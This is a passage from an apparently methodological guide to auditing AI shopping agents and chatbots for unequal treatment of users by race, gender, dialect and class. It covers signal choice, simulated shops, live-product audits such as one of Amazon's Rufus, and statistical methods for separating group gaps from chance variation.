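The simplest method is to put a sentence such as "I am a Black woman" before the request. The auditor writes one template and changes only the words for the group, which isolates the effect of the label. A statement also works for groups that have no characteristic names. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) wanted to include non-binary users in their name tests, but could only choose names common among both men and women. These names don't imply that a user is non-binary, so they relabelled the persona "unisex".

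Explicit statements of a user's group have large effects. Weeber and colleagues tested six kinds of signal on seven models, across 24 combinations of eight question sets and three attributes (age, gender and race). Answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of the 24 combinations when users stated the attribute themselves, in nine when the signal was real people's earlier conversations, and in only one when it was a name in the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts).

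Weeber and colleagues suggest that part of the effect may arise because models treat the statement as a request to take the attribute into account. They warn that very explicit signals may make models appear to personalise more than they do in ordinary use.

Adding a sentence to a request can change the answer regardless of what the sentence says, so an auditor should include one request with a control statement of similar length, such as "I am left-handed", and one with no statement.

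### Names

An auditor can signal a user's group by changing the name in the user's account while keeping the request the same, much as in real use. Auditors usually choose names from official records. Weeber and colleagues, for example, used North Carolina's voter register and kept a name only if 90% of the people who had it shared the attribute it was meant to signal.

Records of who has a name don't measure what people associate with it, so *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) reports ratings of the race people perceive in 1,000 first names and 21 surnames. It also reports ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics, which auditors can use to check what else people associate with a name.

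Names can also signal social class. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) concluded this in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, based on five studies with about 11,500 participants in total. Morla and colleagues checked the 30 names in AgentFairBench by showing the names alone to ten volunteers and four language models. The volunteers identified the intended race every time and the intended gender in 97% of ratings. But they also judged the Black names to be lower-status in 56% of ratings, and never judged the White names that way. In 95% of ratings, they assumed the Hispanic names belonged to people born abroad. They found the Black names less familiar, though slightly easier to pronounce.

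The researchers recruited only ten volunteers, but the models' ratings showed a similar overall pattern. One model rated 93% of the Black names as lower-status, while Qwen rated none of them that way. The same list of names can therefore test mostly race on one model and a mixture of race and class on another.

Names can signal class as well as race, which matters more for shopping than for hiring. If an agent shows cheaper hotels to Tyrone than to Greg, it may be responding to race or to a lower income inferred from the name. To separate the two, an auditor can choose names with similar class ratings or state the same income for every user. Using a different list of names isn't enough. Tonneau and colleagues tried three lists with few names in common and got almost identical patterns of answers (a correlation of about 0.99), but all three lists could carry the same associations with class.

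If an agent treats users named Tyrone and Greg alike, it may not have picked up the racial signal in their names. An auditor can partly check this by asking the model in a separate conversation to guess each user's race, though an association may influence the model's output without showing up in its guess.

Another problem is that a model shown several names at once may identify the request as a bias test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) drew 40 full names from the Elder and Hayes database and asked five models to rank sets of four job applications, loan files or medical cases. When the four files were identical apart from the name, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. They also gave this answer when the files differed only in a detail such as a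 hobby, so the identical text may have revealed the test. When the files also varied in quality, the figure fell to 2%. Auditors of shopping agents can avoid the problem by putting each version of a request in its own conversation.

### Dialect and language

Signaling a user's group through dialect changes the wording of the request itself, so the auditor needs two texts that mean the same thing and differ only in dialect. Such pairs are hard to produce.

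Several earlier audits relied on tweets in African American English that crowdworkers had "translated" into standard American English. Using this dataset, researchers found that models associated the people who wrote the original tweets with less prestigious jobs and with crime. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) reports that the paired tweets differ in more than dialect. The crowdworkers had instructions to expand abbreviations, correct the punctuation and remove emoticons, which made the standard versions more formal. They also removed many swear words, despite instructions to keep nearly all of them. In a search for common swear words, the original contained more than its translation in over 10% of pairs.

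Rude prompts tend to get worse replies in any dialect. A model that replies badly to the original tweets may therefore be reacting to the swearing, the informality or the dialect. The earlier conclusions could still be right, but these pairs can't separate the three explanations. The tweets also have nothing to do with shopping, so an auditor can learn little from them about how an agent would treat a customer.

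Harvey and colleagues suggest recruiting speakers of each dialect to write the requests or, where that costs too much, using a rule-based converter called Multi-VALUE. The converter draws on a database in which 84 linguists recorded how common 235 features are in 51 dialects of English. It takes a sentence in standard English and adds the features of the chosen dialect at random, with a probability that depends on how common each one is:

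- 100% for a feature that the dialect requires
- 60% for one that is neither pervasive nor rare
- 30% for a rare one

Researchers tested Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, with requests written in different dialects. In African American English, for example, "Is this jacket machine washable?" might become "This here jacket machine washable?" To separate the effect of dialect from that of formality, the researchers then removed capitals and punctuation and added typing errors in every dialect, including the standard one. They traced many of Rufus's wrong answers to a missing "is".

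The converter changes grammar and some spellings that reflect pronunciation, but not vocabulary, and it works only for English. It also changes some dialects more than others. The database lists 32 features of Chicano English as rare or more common, compared with 76 for Appalachian English. As a result, many Chicano English prompts came out identical to the standard ones, while the researchers had to redo some Appalachian English prompts because the changes had obscured the meaning. A smaller gap for Chicano English could therefore mean only that the converter had changed those prompts less.

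Language models can translate into a dialect too, but Harvey and colleagues advise against it because models tend to exaggerate a dialect's features. Tonneau and colleagues used a model and had a native speaker of African American English review its translations. The dialect versions still scored at a lower school reading level than the originals, and reading level predicted the answers of all three models on all three kinds of question.

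A model can respond to dialect without inferring race. OLMo 2 never guessed that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models. A user who gets worse help may not care why, but whoever has to fix the agent needs to know, because hiding the user's race would do nothing if the cause is grammar.

Switching to another language changes even more. An agent given a request in Spanish may search different websites, and a translated phrase such as "good value" may not mean quite the same thing.

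### Profile fields

Profile fields are as explicit as a stated identity, but the user doesn't have to mention their group in the request. The auditor fills in fields such as "gender: female", and the agent either receives the whole profile in the prompt or calls a tool to retrieve each attribute. Priyanshu and colleagues tested both versions, and the tool let them record which attributes the agent looked up.

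The tool also lets an auditor test more cleanly whether an attribute causes a gap. The researchers blocked one attribute at a time, so that the tool replied that access was restricted, and compared the recommendations with those based on the full profile. If a gap disappears when the auditor blocks a field, the agent was using that field. If the gap remains, the agent may never have used the field, or it may have inferred the same information from other fields, as when a job title reveals income. To prevent such inference, an auditor can give all users identical values in the remaining fields or vary each field independently.

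Where the signal appears in the prompt can also matter. Weeber and colleagues found that signals in the user's message had stronger effects than those in the system prompt, but an earlier study they cite found the opposite. An auditor should therefore put the signal where it would appear in the real product.

### Emails, past chats and memory

The least explicit signals are details of a person's life in material the agent can read. Auditors have used both invented and real conversations, with very different results.

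In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built 14,000 conversations from templates. After an introduction, the simulated user asked for advice six times, each time about a food, drink, hobby or character trait. These topics were neutral in some conversations, such as bread, and stereotypically associated with one group in others, such as miso soup for Asian users or beer for men. The researchers then used probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect from a model's internal activity which group it associated with the user.

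After conversations containing Asian stereotypes, the probe for Gemma 2 9B detected "Asian" in 98.8% of cases, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 24.6% and zero. But when the user asked directly what group they belonged to, no model named the stereotyped group more than 2% of the time. Asking a model to guess the user's group can therefore miss an association it has formed.

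Some associations persisted even when the user had stated a different identity. In conversations where a user's interests clashed with their stated gender, the probe for Llama detected the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases. The associations sometimes affected the answers. After a conversation containing Asian stereotypes, Llama wrote a story about "my culture" that featured Korean street food and K-pop.

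Real conversations give much weaker signals. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) added the same questions to the end of about 34,500 conversations from two public collections and compared three models' answers. The users in these conversations had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other attributes. Where the suggested salary differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two furthest apart averaged $360 and never exceeded $571, while the gap between individual conversations reached $20,000.

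A fourth model, Kimi K2.6, guessed seven attributes of the users. Its guesses beat always naming the largest group for only two attributes, gender and English proficiency.

Conversation topic had the most influence on the salaries models suggested. They suggested higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about tight budgets or job searches. Younger users talked about job searches more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower suggestions. Topic can therefore act as a proxy for age even if the model never infers the user's age. But topic is only a partial explanation, since including it in the statistical model reduced the estimated influence of users' attributes by about 14%.

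The two studies are compatible. The templates packed six stereotypes into one short exchange, which few real people would do, so the templates show what a model can infer but not how often it will. The real conversations probably understate what a shopping agent could infer. An agent with access to an inbox may have years of receipts to draw on, while each user in the study contributed only one conversation at a time, and many of those conversations began with an assigned question.

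Priyanshu and colleagues varied how many of the emails the agent could open, setting the limit at none, two, four, six, eight or all. A lower limit doesn't always weaken the signal, because if the agent opens only the emails about money, a larger share of what it reads is about the user's wealth.

### Crossing race with gender

Most names convey both race and gender, and a test that varies only one of them can miss unequal treatment altogether. Suppose an agent recommends laptops at these average prices:

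| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black users | $800 | $1,000 | $900 |
| White users | $1,000 | $800 | $900 |
| Average | $900 | $900 | $900 |

A test of race would find no gap, and neither would a test of gender. Yet Black women see laptops that are $200 cheaper than those shown to White women or Black men. A crossed design tests every combination and calculates the interaction, which is how much the gender gap differs between racial groups:

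interaction = (Black women − Black men) − (White women − White men)

Here it is (−$200) − $200 = −$400. If gender made the same difference in both groups, it would be zero.

Crossing race and gender also keeps their effects separate, which would be hard to do if most of the Black names on a list were men's. Morla and colleagues use five names for each of six combinations of race and gender, and reuse surnames within a racial group, so Lakisha Washington and Jamal Washington, for example, differ only in their first names.

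However, combining attributes multiplies the number of personas. Weeber and colleagues tested three genders, four racial groups and three age bands one at a time, which takes ten personas. Testing every combination would take 36. Their study already needed 10.5 million answers, so they left combinations out, and their results can't show whether, say, older Black women get different advice from older White women. Priyanshu and colleagues kept the number to 32 by limiting each attribute to two values, but this hides differences among the people grouped under each value.

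### Invented personas and real people

Personas avoid the uncontrolled differences between real people, but someone has to invent them, and the invented details may also differ between groups. In Alexander, Li and colleagues' *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a language model wrote 20 personas for each group, with names, backgrounds, personalities and preferences. Agents then played these personas and made everyday decisions. In a shopping audit, the personas would be the agent's customers, but having a model write them could cause the same problem. If the model gives one group thriftier tastes, an agent that recommends cheaper goods to that group may be following the profile.

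Alexander and colleagues checked their scenarios for hints about the attribute under test. Two researchers read each scenario without knowing the attribute and tried to guess it. Both guessed correctly for 40 scenarios, which they then reviewed together, discarding 26. Auditors could screen shopping requests in the same way.

Recruited users have real histories and can say whether a recommendation suits them. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) had 800 ChatGPT and Gemini users ask the chatbots test questions from their own accounts, and compared the answers with those the models gave without any history. It concludes that tests without a history do not capture how models behave once they personalise.

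Simulating the user's opinion is no easier. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four language models could predict which outputs of a personalised research tool its users had liked. None did better than always guessing the more common answer. Auditors who measure preference alignment by having a model judge what users would enjoy therefore need to check its judgements against those of real people.

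But real users differ in many ways, so a gap between recruited men and women could come from their jobs, their interests or how they write. The recruits may also be unrepresentative. Neplenbroek and colleagues, for instance, used conversations with people who came through data-labelling platforms. A useful compromise is to attach the same request to many real conversation histories, as Neplenbroek and colleagues did. Auditors can also match the histories by topic. In one of their two datasets, Tonneau and colleagues grouped conversations that Black and White men and women had all started with the same question.

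### What a difference in treatment shows

An audit's result can depend on which signal the auditor chooses. Tonneau and colleagues examined nine combinations of model and type of question. In eight of them, results favoured Black users with at least one signal and White users with another, by margins too large to attribute to chance. An audit with a single signal would have contradicted the direction that most signals agreed on 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, but the disagreement means that no single signal can represent "the effect of race". Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several signals that real users send, and reporting the result for each instead of an overall average.

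What an auditor may conclude depends on the signal:

| Signal | A difference shows that the agent responds to | If there is no difference, it may still |
|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | The label, when a user volunteers it | Respond to less direct signs |
| Name | Something the name conveys, such as race, class or birthplace | Respond to the group when the signal is clearer |
| Dialect | Text written that way | Serve real speakers worse, if they write differently from the test |
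| Profile field | That field, if blocking it removes the gap | Infer the attribute from other data |
| Emails and chats | Something in the material, possibly only its topic | Infer more from a longer history |

Morla and colleagues follow this rule for names in their own audit. They attribute any difference to everything a name conveys, and they don't interpret any result for the Hispanic names as an effect of race, because people assume those names belong to immigrants.

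## Should an audit test the model, a simulated shop or the live product?

After choosing a group signal, an auditor must decide whether to send requests directly to the language model, to an agent in a simulated shop, or to the live product that customers use. Only a test of the live product can show that the product gives unequal results, but the other two tests make it easier to find out why.

| | Model alone | Simulated shop | Live product |
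|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Everything in the request | Also the products, prices and layout | Little beyond the request and the account |
| Realism | No catalogue, memory or hidden instructions | A real choice between products in an invented shop | What customers see, if the test account resembles theirs |
| Cost | Low, even for millions of requests | Low once the shop exists | High, because tests are slow and often manual |
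| Can establish | That the model responds to a group signal | Which features of the products drive the response | That the product gives unequal results on the test requests |

An auditor with enough time can use all three, searching widely for possible gaps with the model, finding their causes in the simulated shop, and running a smaller live test to check that customers would see the gaps.

### The model alone

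Companies let developers send requests to a model through an application programming interface (API). A program can send the same request thousands of times and fix settings such as the model version, so auditors can search very broadly. Alexander and colleagues covered 268 everyday activities, including shopping and childcare, and found 506 decisions that a model made differently when it played people of different races, genders or political views. Other auditors can use these decisions as a list of places to look, but the count doesn't measure how common such differences are, because the researchers discarded scenarios with small differences and tried up to three replacements.

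Besides the model, a shopping product has a catalogue, a memory of the user, a system prompt written by the company, and software that runs searches and may send different requests to different models. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured how much additions like these matter by putting identical questions from nine standard tests to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, through both the API and the ordinary chat page. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. Repeated answers also agreed with each other slightly more often through the API (96.9% of the time) than on the chat page (94.8%).

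One of the nine tests measures reliance on social stereotypes. On a sample of 200 of its questions, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% against 91.5%) but lower on the chat page (90.8% against 93.9%). An auditor who used only the API would have wrongly concluded that GPT 5.4 Thinking was the less biased model for ChatGPT's users.

The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the chat page. Adding approximate versions of the companies' system prompts reduced the average size of the difference only from 6.5 to 6.4 points, which could be chance. Changing the randomness settings did not significantly change accuracy. Companies don't disclose which model version the chat page uses, so part of the difference may come from comparing two versions.

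These results are about accuracy, not gaps between groups. If the chat page made answers three points worse for everyone, an API test would still measure the right gap. But the loss may not be equal across groups, and the reversal on the stereotype test is a reason to check.

### A simulated shop

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES to find out what makes an agent choose one product over another. The agent receives a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and puts one in the basket. The products are real Amazon listings in eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines.

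In the main experiment, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each category. In each version they:

- shuffled the positions of the eight products
- multiplied each price by a random factor, usually between about 0.75 and 1.35
- moved each rating up or down by as much as 80% of its distance from five stars
- multiplied each number of reviews by a random factor
- put a "Sponsored" badge on one to four products, and "Overall Pick" and low-stock badges on others

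Because chance decides all of these features, a good product is no more likely than a bad one to have a low price or a prominent position. The researchers could therefore estimate the separate effect of each feature with a standard model of choice, the conditional logit. It gives every product a score:

score = a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(number of reviews) + effects of position, badges and the product itself

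The chance that the agent picks a product depends on its score relative to the others:

P(product j) = exp(score of j) ÷ Σ exp(score of k), summed over all eight products

The table shows what happens to a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge added | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
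| "Sponsored" badge added | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating raised by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

A product's position on the page also affected the models' choices. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product about five times as often in the middle of the top row as in the bottom right corner. The effect persisted when the researchers told the models to ignore position, and also when they replaced the screenshot with a plain list of data. So if a real shop sorts its products differently for two users, an agent that treats both users alike may still buy them different things. A simulated shop can rule this out by showing the agent the same page for both users.

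ACES doesn't compare groups of users. Its standard request is for something that would suit a typical person. To test for unequal treatment, an auditor could run every page twice, changing only a group signal between runs, such as the user's name or a profile field. Priyanshu and colleagues' flight experiment works much like this.

The auditor would also have to change the formula. Adding the user's group as one more term would achieve nothing, because the term would be the same for all eight products and would cancel out. The group has to be multiplied by a feature of the product:

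score = a × ln(price) + d × group × ln(price) + the other terms

Here "group" is 1 for wealthy users and 0 for poor ones. Since a is negative, a positive d means high prices deter the agent less when it shops for wealthy users.

Suppose a shop sells two products that differ only in price, one at $100 and the other at $200. If a is −1.6, close to the published estimates for Claude and GPT-4.1, the agent picks the cheaper product for about 75% of poor users. If d is 0.8, it does so for about 64% of wealthy users. The average price is then about $125 for poor users and $136 for wealthy users, a gap of about $12 before rounding.

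An auditor should also include interaction terms between the user's group and features other than price, such as ratings and badges. If an agent chose more randomly for wealthy users, its responses to price, ratings and badges would all look weaker. If only its response to price changes, the agent is probably making an assumption about money.

The method can detect such changes. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to prioritise price and ignore position, the estimate of a fell from −1.6 to −9.2.

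ACES leaves out much of real shopping. The agent can't search, open a product page or compare more than eight items, so the test would miss any gap between groups caused by how the agent words its searches. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which today's agents often use.

Results can go out of date quickly. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one, a slight preference for the bottom row became a clear preference for the top row. One fitness watch's share of choices fell by about 25 percentage points, although the shop hadn't changed. An auditor should therefore record the exact model version and repeat the test after every update.

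### The live product

Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, audited product recommendations where consumers see them. They took 117 questions about physical products from collections of real chatbot conversations and sent each three times to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results. They also sent the questions to the ChatGPT and Gemini APIs, typically within a fifth of a second of the matching request on the website.

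The recommended products changed a great deal even when nothing about the user changed. The researchers measured the overlap between two answers as the number of products in both, divided by the number in at least one. Between repeats of the same question, the average overlap was 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.42 for AI Overviews. For two lists of five products, 0.18 means one or two products in common. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Even so, an auditor who asks ChatGPT once as a man and once as a woman will almost always get different products, whether or not gender has any effect.

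The systems also differed in how firmly they recommended products. ChatGPT expressed a preference in the first person, as in "my pick", in 79% of answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. An audit that records only product names would miss differences in firmness, such as when two users see the same three laptops but the system firmly recommends the most expensive to only one of them.

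The researchers compared the websites with the APIs by looking at the sources shown beside the answers. For the same question, ChatGPT's website and API had on average only 12.0% of their source sites in common, and Gemini's had 14.8%. Even two identical requests on the same website shared only 26.0% of their source sites for ChatGPT and 29.8% for Gemini. The overlap between website and API was therefore about half the overlap between two requests on the website.

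Gemini's API also cited YouTube and Reddit much more often than its website did, while ChatGPT's API relied more on manufacturers' sites than its website did. An agent that reads manufacturers' pages may well recommend different products from one that reads reviews, but the comparison covered only sources, not recommendations. The researchers also couldn't confirm that the website and the API used the same model.

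The study shows that an auditor can't treat an API's answers as a record of what consumers see, and that a live audit needs many repeats. It didn't compare groups of users.

### The Rufus audit

Harvey and colleagues compared groups, or at least the ways they write, in their audit of Amazon's assistant, Rufus. Rufus was a good case for a live test because Amazon built it on its own language model and connected it to the store's catalogue and customer reviews. Auditors could have learned little about it from results for other companies' models.

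The researchers started with 30 questions that Amazon had published, either as suggestions or as examples of what shoppers were asking. They included "Where is my order?" and "Is this jacket machine washable?" The researchers wrote each question in six varieties of English (standard American, African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean) and at four levels of formality in each variety, which gave 30 × 6 × 4 = 720 prompts.

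The researchers typed the prompts into the Amazon app by hand, using a new account and clearing the chat after each one. For questions about a particular item, they picked a product at random from the first page of search results and asked from its page. They sent each prompt only once, because Rufus had consistently given the same answer to repeated prompts. Three repeats would have meant 2,160 manual queries. Auditors of today's ChatGPT couldn't rely on a single answer to each prompt.

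The researchers scored every answer on two measures of quality:

- *Unsureness* meant that Rufus asked for clarification or said it couldn't get the information.
- *Incorrectness* meant that the answer was factually wrong. If the question was about a particular product, Rufus had to point to relevant text on its page. If it was about an order, Rufus had to link to the user's orders.

The two measures capture different harms. A shopper who gets an unsure answer knows to try again, while one who gets a wrong answer may buy the wrong thing.

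Rufus was significantly more often unsure when prompts were in Indian or Singaporean English than when they were in standard American English, and significantly more often wrong when they were in African American, Indian or Singaporean English. Typing errors made these problems worse. When all the prompts contained typing errors, Rufus was still significantly more often wrong in Singaporean English than in standard American English.

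Many of the errors came from a missing "is". Speakers of African American and Singaporean English often leave out the verb "to be", as in "This jacket machine washable?" Among prompts about a particular product, Rufus failed on 25 of the 36 that omitted the verb (69%), compared with 6 of the 108 that included it (6%). It searched for other products instead of answering. All these prompts are variants of six questions, so they are not independent trials, but a difference this large is unlikely to result from chance differences in wording.

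The missing verb can't explain all the extra wrong answers, because questions in Indian English also drew more of them, and the pattern isn't common there. But it gives Amazon a specific problem to fix. It is also a clear case of disparate impact, since Rufus can fail on a sentence pattern without inferring anything about who wrote it.

The audit shows that the product, as Amazon's customers used it, handled these texts unequally. It can't show which part of the product caused the difference. The language model may have misinterpreted the sentence, or the software around it may have mistaken a question without a verb for a search. Someone inside Amazon could test each part separately.

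### An imitation of the product

Outside auditors who can't test a product at scale sometimes imitate it by giving a publicly available model the instructions they believe the product uses. Harvey and colleagues built an imitation of Rufus to see how well this works. They gave GPT-4o mini a text said to be Rufus's instructions, though they couldn't confirm it was authentic, and automatically sent the model 1,620 prompts.

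On prompts that both systems received, the imitation matched the real Rufus more than 90% of the time in whether it gave an unsure answer. Both gave unsure answers more often to prompts in the less privileged dialects.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If two unrelated systems each gave unsure answers to 5% of prompts, they would agree on about 90% of prompts by chance, nearly always because both gave confident answers. A better check would measure how often the imitation gave an unsure answer when the real Rufus did.

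The imitation also had no access to Amazon's products, so the researchers couldn't score its answers for correctness. It therefore couldn't have revealed the most striking failure, in which Rufus ignored a product page and searched for something else.

Harvey and colleagues suggest building an imitation only when a full test of the real product is out of reach and the auditor knows both the underlying model and its instructions. Rufus met neither condition, and they used it mainly to demonstrate the method. They also advise against scoring an imitation on tasks that the real product handles with separate software. For example, Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot uses a calculator, so an imitation's arithmetic mistakes would not be evidence about the real chatbot. The auditor should always run a small test on the real product to check whether the imitation behaves like it.

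Unlike the live product, a good imitation lets the auditor change one part at a time, such as a line in the instructions, and see whether the gap between groups changes.

### Test accounts and real users

Researchers audited websites for discrimination long before shopping agents existed. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) described five types of audit. Course slides from Penn HCI, a University of Pennsylvania research group, list them as code, noninvasive user, scraping, sock puppet and crowdsourced audits.

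- A code audit examines the program itself. This works poorly for language models, because their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody can simply read.
- A noninvasive user audit asks people about their normal use of a service. It is cheap, but people only know what they were shown.
- A scraping audit sends many requests to a service and records the answers, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did.
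- A sock puppet audit uses test accounts that pose as different users. This is the matched pair in its live form.
- A crowdsourced audit recruits people to run the tests.

*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* describes a crowdsourced audit in which participants pasted 13 set prompts into their own chatbot accounts and copied the answers into a survey. Nine of the prompts asked for recommendations, such as films, restaurants and haircuts. The chatbots' answers varied far more than the API's. For example, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API's answers to a request for company recommendations, but in 35% of the chatbots' answers.

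The study also tried to reproduce this variety with three kinds of sock puppet. Two added other people's past conversations to the request, and the answers still varied less than those real users got. The third added a written profile of an invented user, and the answers often varied more than those real users got. Profiles may therefore exaggerate how much an agent's recommendations differ between real users.

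Some of the extra variety may come from the chat pages themselves rather than the participants' personal histories, since the pages can differ from the API even for users without a history. An auditor could separate the two effects by having each participant ask the same question again with memory switched off.

Users can also donate records of what an assistant has told them. These records come from real use, and they include things an auditor wouldn't think to test. But each person asked for something different, so the records are more useful for supplying controlled tests with realistic questions or histories than for comparing groups directly.

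Recruiting people also limits how much an audit can test. The study used only 13 prompts because participants dropped out of longer surveys. Thirteen prompts are enough to reveal a large difference across many users, but too few to test many products or repeat each question dozens of times.

### What else changes in a live product

In a live test, two users' results can differ for reasons unrelated to their group. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes the content such audits study as dynamic and ephemeral. An auditor has to save each answer when it appears, because it may never appear again.

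Location is the easiest difference to control. An agent may suggest different shops in Boston and Dallas, so both members of a matched pair should appear to be in the same place. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent their website requests through home internet connections in the Netherlands. For ChatGPT and Gemini, they also set the browser's language and time zone to match.

Stock and prices change by the hour. If the cheapest television sells out between two requests, the second user will see a higher price. Auditors can send both requests at the same moment, as researchers do when they compare prices between shoppers. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that opened every chat window, entered the question in each and waited until all were ready before submitting. Auditors should also record which items were in stock, and vary which group's request goes first if the two can't be simultaneous.

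Company experiments are harder to deal with because outsiders can't see them. Companies often give some accounts a trial version of a product to compare it with the usual one. Suppose half the accounts have a trial version that recommends more expensive goods. If an auditor uses one account for women and one for men, there is a 50% chance that the two accounts have different versions. Repeating the request from the same accounts won't help, because each may stay on its version throughout. The auditor needs to use many accounts and assign the group signal to them at random. Where possible, the auditor should also test both groups in turn on each account, clearing its memory in between.

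Live audits are slow. Wang and colleagues collected data for eleven weeks, sending at most 150 queries per three-hour window to avoid overloading the services. At that rate, sending the 14.8 million prompts that Tonneau and colleagues sent directly to models would take more than 30 years. A service's terms of use may also restrict automated testing.

Account history is the most awkward factor to handle, because some audits need to exclude its effects and others need to measure them. Wang and colleagues switched off memory, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues didn't log in. Both choices are sensible for comparing a website with an API, but they remove most of the personal data that could lead a shopping agent to treat people unequally.

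To test what an agent does with such data, an auditor has to give the accounts a history. The two accounts in a pair can have the same past orders, messages and searches, except for the few items that signal the user's group. The auditor has to build these histories before the test and keep the agent from adding to them during it. If one account's first request happens to get an expensive suggestion and the agent remembers it, later suggestions may be expensive too, and one chance result will look like a consistent pattern. Where the product allows it, the auditor can prevent this by restoring both accounts to their starting histories before each request.

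## How is a gap between groups told from chance?

An agent may give different answers to the same request. When the firm SparkToro repeated prompts to ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews, each returned the same list of brands less than 1% of the time, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*. If an agent recommends a $210 flight to a woman and a $230 flight to a man, it may be responding to gender, or the $20 difference may be chance variation that could also occur between two women with identical profiles. To tell which, an auditor has to know how much the answers vary when nothing about the user changes.

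### The noise floor

The noise floor is how much an agent's answers vary when the request stays the same. To measure it, the auditor sends an identical request several times and compares the answers from these repeats, called replicates. For prices, the noise floor is the average difference between two replicates. For a choice such as economy or business class, it is the flip rate, which is the share of pairs of replicates in which the choice differs.

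Answers vary mainly because a model picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely word. But even temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers, because rounding errors can depend on what else the server is processing. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran four models on their own computer at temperature zero, and three never changed a decision. A model on a company's server still changed decisions in 2.3% of comparisons. The researchers advise auditors to use the real product's settings.

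In their test of agents making medical decisions, the main model was given 16 invented cases ten times each, and its decision differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicted it. An auditor therefore can't use another model's noise floor, or use the floor for flights to judge a gap in insurance.

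In a small pilot, changing the patient's description to a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions. That looks alarming until one learns that repeating the original description changed 5 of 24. (The researchers had also reworded one prompt, which affected both counts.)

Audits of recommendation lists also need to measure how much the lists vary by chance. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) compares the overlap between brands recommended to different personas with the overlap between reruns for the same persona. Without the rerun figure, differences between personas could be due to chance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT's product lists differed from one another about as much as they differed from those of a separate system, AI Overviews.

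However, a flip rate no higher than the noise floor doesn't show that an agent treats groups equally. Bellibatlu and colleagues derive the reason:

expected flip rate between two groups = average of the groups' noise floors + (difference in probability)²

Suppose an agent recommends business class to 50% of poor users and 60% of wealthy ones. A poor user and a wealthy user will get different classes 50% of the time, but so will two identical poor users, and two identical wealthy users will get different classes 48% of the time. The ten-point gap therefore raises the flip rate, the share of pairs given different classes, by only 0.1², or one percentage point, above the within-group average of 49%.

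Counting the flips in each direction solves this problem. Among 1,000 pairs, about 300 would have business class only for the wealthy user and 200 only for the poor one. McNemar's test calculates how often chance would produce an imbalance at least this large if each differing pair were equally likely to go either way. Here, that would happen less than once in 10,000 times.

### Counting requests instead of answers

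Repeating one request a thousand times only measures how the agent handles that request. The agent might treat users equally when they ask for hotels but not when they ask for flights. The unit of analysis should therefore be the matched set (one request in all its versions for different groups), however many times the auditor repeats each version.

Suppose an auditor sends 36 requests for a wealthy and a poor user, ten times each. For each request, the auditor averages the repeats and subtracts one group's price from the other's. The 36 gaps average $12, with a standard deviation of $45. The uncertainty in the average is

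standard error = standard deviation ÷ √(number of requests) = $45 ÷ 6 = $7.50

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from −$3 to $27. If the auditor repeated the audit many times with new requests, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. This one contains zero, so the data are compatible with no gap, but also with a gap of $27. With the same standard deviation, an auditor who wrongly counted all 360 repeats as separate evidence would get an interval of $7 to $17 and report a gap with unjustified confidence.

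When the data don't follow a bell curve, auditors often use a bootstrap. They draw whole matched sets at random from the audit, allowing repeats, and recalculate the gap. They do this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval for the gap.

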